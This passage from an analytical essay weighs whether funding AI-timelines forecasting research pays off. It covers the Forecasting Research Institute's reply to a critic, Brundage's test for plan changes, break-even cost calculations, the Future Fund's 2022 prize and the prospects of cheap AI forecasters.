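An economist defended forecasting with evidence from social science, where researchers forecast the results of experiments to decide how many participants they need. Averaging several people's predictions cut the squared error by about 60%, and five people were enough to get much of the benefit. Abramovitch had suggested that funders could ask three smart people what they think, and the economist pointed out that this is itself a kind of forecasting. If the pattern also holds for AI, a funder can get much of the value of a large panel by asking a few people, which weakens the case for large panels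 more than the case for forecasting.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's reply

The institute's chief executive replied to Abramovitch, disclosing the conflict of interest and arguing that most of the benefit isn't public. According to the chief executive, the institute has influenced AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, advised senior American national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies, but can't share many of the details.

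The clearest public example comes from the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to human survival. The forecasters expected models to reach the top of most existing AI benchmarks within a few years. They also found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about the effects of AI. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. The chief executive says the institute was told that the tournament played a part in the decision.

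Other examples show that people read the forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index*, RAND and major newspapers have cited the institute's work. The chief executive points out that 80,000 Hours uses timelines in its career advice and that *AI 2027* inspired popular videos. But a citation doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. The reply compares the institute with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also hard to trace, and admits that most attempts to evaluate such organisations have been disappointing.

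The chief executive also criticized the field. The institute's experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress in AI capabilities, and the institute hasn't yet identified which forecasters decision-makers should trust. It has recruited few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so it can't properly compare their record with that of more cautious experts. The chief executive wants the probabilities to come with more detailed research, and is still unsure whether forecasting research will have enough impact.

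The confidential examples are hard for a general reader to weigh, because the only evidence is the word of someone whose organisation depends on grants. A funder can ask to see the details in private and interview the officials. It should also ask what the officials would have done without the forecasts. If a company had already decided to strengthen its protections against biological misuse, a forecast that supported the decision may have been reassuring without changing anything.

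### Has anyone changed their plans for good reason?

Abramovitch's demand for results resembles a test Brundage set four years earlier. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, he said he would think better of timelines research if he saw several historical cases of people reasonably changing their plans because of it, for reasons that went beyond AGI being plausible this century. He would be particularly impressed if people without special expertise had done the research.

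| Case | Did plans change? | Did the change need a better timeline? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy seeks better AI benchmarks | Yes | No, it used forecasts of benchmark scores | Public citation and the institute's account |
| People choose careers and projects by timeline | Yes | Often | Anecdotes, some of them about bad choices |
| AI companies and governments consult forecasters | Reportedly | Unclear, since much of the work concerns biological and cyber risks | Confidential |
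| Epoch invests some of its reserves in AI shares | Yes | No | Epoch's own account |
| Funders become more cautious about cultivated meat | Plausibly | Yes, but for a different technology | One commenter's opinion, which another questions |

The benchmark case has the best evidence. It also shows forecasting working as it should, because an unexpected finding led a funder to pay for something that would otherwise have been scarce. But the finding was about tests becoming too easy, not when powerful AI would arrive.

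Careers provide the most direct evidence that timelines change plans, but some of the changes were probably mistakes. Elmore saw people drop good projects for worse ones, and she thinks they would have been better off hearing about 90% less of the timelines debate. Ord also thinks he gave timelines too much weight when he ruled out writing another book. Passing Brundage's test would require showing that people who followed timelines made better choices than similar people who didn't, and nobody seems to have tried.

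Epoch AI's investments are an unusually clear case of a plan that takes timelines into account. Epoch holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, when its work would matter most and demand for its data should grow. But an organisation only needs to believe that rapid progress is possible to make this investment, so the case fails Brundage's second condition.

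Research on cultivated meat is the closest analogue in another field. One commenter thought people were too optimistic about how soon companies could grow meat cheaply from cells. Campaigns for cage-free hens were a good alternative, so the commenter thought Open Philanthropy's research on the difficulty had plausibly improved the use of millions of dollars. This is a real case of the two-plan example, since the research found that the technology would arrive late and the funder was near its threshold for switching plans. But a second commenter doubted that the research had moved people's views in the right direction.

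None of these cases clearly meets all of Brundage's conditions. That counts against timelines research, but how much depends on how often a good programme would produce a clear success. Suppose each project in a worthwhile programme has a 5% chance of changing an important decision. There would be about a 60% chance that ten projects changed no important decisions, so ten failures would barely distinguish this programme from a useless one. The chance that fifty projects changed none would be only 8%, so a funder should be worried after fifty failures. This assumes that somebody would notice and record a change, which is optimistic because officials rarely explain which forecast persuaded them.

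Brundage also said he would change his mind if he saw realistic examples in which moderately different timelines led to very different policies. He nearly accepted one when Shulman argued that a funder could buy chips or stakes in AI companies, but no documented purchase has followed from a timelines study. He would also value timelines work more if it helped with other useful work. Measurement is the best candidate, because AI companies need many of the same tests that forecasters need.

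### Persuading people is a separate benefit

A forecast can also help by convincing others of what its author already believes. When Brundage came to think that policymakers need a credible sense of urgency, he expected measurements of AI capabilities, and extrapolations from them, to be critical in providing it. He also thought people dismissed claims of urgency from AI companies as hype, which was one reason he wanted to work outside the industry. An independent forecast can therefore persuade people who would dismiss the same forecast from a company.

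Research can provide this benefit without narrowing anyone's uncertainty. In the two-plan example, suppose an official gives early AI a 5% chance when the evidence supports 50%. The official would build first. At 50%, building first scores 5.5 and acting now scores 7, so explaining the existing evidence well enough to change the official's mind would be worth 1.5 points, even if researchers had learned nothing new. Moving the official from 5% to 30% would gain nothing, because acting now is the better plan only above 38.5%.

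Persuasion can also do harm. If the evidence supported 20% and a vivid forecast convinced the official that it was 50%, the official would act now and lose 2.4 points. Careful research has an advantage here because it should be more likely to persuade people of something true. But a funder that mainly wants to persuade officials should compare the cost of a new forecast with that of briefings, articles and demonstrations of what current models can do.

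There is some evidence that forecasts reach powerful people. A Swift Centre forecaster replying to Abramovitch cited *AI 2027* as a valuable product of forecasting and believed the US vice-president had read it. Even if he had, that wouldn't show which policies changed.

In 2022 Brundage also saw a risk to reputation, though he considered this his weakest argument. Outsiders might distrust a community that seemed to spend too much time speculating about something so uncertain, particularly when the speculators lacked relevant skills. Published forecasts of short timelines might also encourage companies to race, which would do much more harm if it happened.

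### A break-even calculation

A funder can work out how much research would have to improve its decisions to be worth the cost, even without knowing exactly how much it will improve them. If research costs *C* and guides a budget *B*, it pays for itself when it improves the results of that budget by more than about *C/B*. For example, spending 1% of the budget on research leaves 1% less for everything else, so the remaining money has to do about 1% more good.

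We can use the commenter's estimate of $10 million a year for AI-related forecasting as *C*, and the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 as *B*. The research would then have to improve the results of that spending by about 1% to be worth its cost. But some of the money went to global health, farm animals and other causes, many of which depend little on when AI arrives. If timelines could guide only $200 million of it, the required improvement would be 5%.

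The budget could grow quickly. *Closing the LTFF*, which explains why the Long-Term Future Fund is closing, reports that other funders want to know how to use billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. EA Funds, which ran that fund, is starting a Transformative AI Fund because it too expects a lot of new money. The last column of the table shows the case where new gifts double the $1 billion.

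| Yearly cost | Needed if it guides $200 million | Needed if it guides $1 billion | Needed if it guides $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $150,000 study | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| $10 million of grants | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The grants and 100 person-years of unpaid time | 15% | 3% | 1.5% |

The last row assumes that each person-year is worth $200,000, so that the time adds $20 million. Both of these figures are invented.

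In Cook's spending model, knowing for certain which of his two forecasts was right would add at most about 10% to the value of an undecided funder's spending, and about 2% if the funder was already 90% sure of the shorter forecast. The $10 million of grants could therefore pay for itself if the research guided $1 billion of spending and gave an undecided funder important information. It would almost certainly not pay for itself if the research guided $200 million and the funder was already 90% sure.

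Timelines research has to add less to be worth its cost if money has diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer found that 10% more money improved results by only 4.7%. At that rate, taking 1% from the budget would lose about half a per cent of the results, so the research would have to add only that much to make up for it. This applies to the money spent on the research but not to people's time.

If funders often ignore the findings, the research has to improve spending by more when they do use it to be worth its cost. Suppose timelines affect a fifth of the budget, and a year's research has a one in four chance of changing how the funder spends that fifth. To improve overall results by 1% on average, the research would have to improve the results from that fifth by 20% whenever it changed the plan. Going by Cook's results, small revisions to a forecast won't produce an improvement that large.

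One $150,000 study easily passes the test if a funder uses it, but if ten studies give the same answer, the benefit has to be divided among them. A funder considering an eleventh should count only what it would add to the first ten. Existing forecasts are free and may already have brought most of the benefit.

The institute's chief executive makes a similar argument in reply to Abramovitch. Governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on clearer forecasts. Adding government money makes *C/B* tiny, but a government is much less likely than a philanthropist to change its budget because of a forecast. The larger budget should therefore count only in proportion to the chance that anyone uses the research.

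### The cost of people's time

The time spent on timelines research may well cost more than the grants. In 2022 Brundage estimated that smart people had spent at least dozens of person-years on timelines, and possibly hundreds or thousands. Abramovitch estimates that effective altruists and their associates have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting of all kinds. At $200,000 per person-year, 50 person-years would be worth $10 million and 1,000 would be worth $200 million, twice Abramovitch's estimate of the grants.

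These figures overstate the cost in two ways. Grants pay some of these people's salaries, so adding their time to the grants counts it twice. Much of the rest is part-time activity on sites such as Manifold, and people who do it for fun might otherwise have spent the time on another hobby. The time is a real loss when it comes from people who would have done useful work on AI, and it may be worth much more than their salary. EA Funds thinks the field has too few organisations for the money that is coming. If so, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and a funder should worry more about whose time a project uses than about its budget.

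The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from FTX, tried in 2022 to attract exactly such people. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three propositions:

- AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043.
- AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100.
- If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential because it loses control of AGI.

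*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (2022) objected that the prize could draw people away from solving AI safety. It argued that a research community works best when people do what they themselves consider most effective, and that a large reward for a narrow set of tasks interferes with this. A technical solution to AI alignment would also have changed the fund's third probability, but the fund presented the prize as a forecasting contest.

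The post uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to argue that forecasting can help only so much. If one part of a program takes a tenth of the running time, making that part instantaneous speeds up the whole program by only about 11%, because the rest takes as long as before. Similarly, perfect forecasts can't improve the part of AI safety work that doesn't depend on forecasts. The author also expected work on solutions to teach people more about timelines than forecasting teaches them about solutions. A researcher who tries to align a model learns how hard alignment is, but a perfect timeline forecast wouldn't give them a method for doing it.

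Another commenter replied that information was especially valuable to the Future Fund. If it had concluded that disaster was very likely, it might have moved almost all its money to AI. For a fund giving away $100 million, a $1.5 million prize would need to improve results by only 1.5% to be worth its cost.

A day after posting, the author thought less of the general argument and said the details of each case would usually matter more. Under the revised version, as under Raiffa and Schlaifer's method, forecasting is wasteful only for people whose choice new evidence is unlikely to change. That is true of an alignment researcher who would do the same work on any timeline, but it may not have been true of the Future Fund. So a prize can be worth the fund's money even if working on it is a bad use of that researcher's month.

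Nobody found out whether the prize would have changed the fund's spending, because FTX collapsed before the fund could award it.

Sempere thinks people spend far too long on whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2030. He finds it easier to describe the least that will change by 2040, assuming that existing technologies such as driverless cars and language models keep spreading. He considers such scenarios already useful for planning. They could help someone designing a pension system or a degree course, but not a funder deciding whether to make a large purchase this year.

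### Will AI forecasters make this cheaper?

AI systems can already answer forecasting questions cheaply. The top-ranked bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest each cost about $1.40 per question to run, or $140 for 100 questions. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, eight superforecasters each spent about 20 minutes per question. At that rate, 100 questions would take them 267 hours and cost $20,000, assuming $75 an hour. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive likewise expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

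Whether the forecasts will be as good is less certain. Professional forecasters won all four Metaculus contests up to mid-2025, as described earlier. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals, it thought AI forecasters were close to matching the pooled forecasts of ordinary people and would soon match or beat the best superforecasters. The institute's chief executive said in 2026 that AI forecasters could catch up within about a year if trends continued. Open Philanthropy gave $610,000 to Mantic, which builds AI forecasters, to improve them and apply them to AI governance.

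Cheap AI forecasts would help most with work that needs many forecasts. To find the questions that would change people's minds, researchers have to ask for probabilities on each branch of many conditional trees, and people get tired of this after a few dozen. AI could do it without tiring and produce a new set after every model release. Decision-makers could also give it confidential documents, which the institute has heard matters especially to them. But Coefficient Giving warned applicants that a forecast can be accurate without being useful. Its example was a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which has no clear policy implication for most people.

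The savings will be smaller for timelines themselves. Forecasters can check a bot against thousands of questions about elections and prices that resolve within months, but not against the arrival of AGI. A bot that answers those questions well may still forecast AGI badly, and nobody will know in time. The most influential recent evidence on timelines came from METR's study inside Anthropic. An AI forecaster without that access would have had to work from public data. AI can help to build tests and analyse results, but companies still have to let outsiders in, and people still have to judge work that no program can score.

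A funder could therefore delay some spending. If AI matches the best human forecasters within a year or two, large human panels on short-term questions will then be poor value, so they are worth paying for now only when a decision can't wait.
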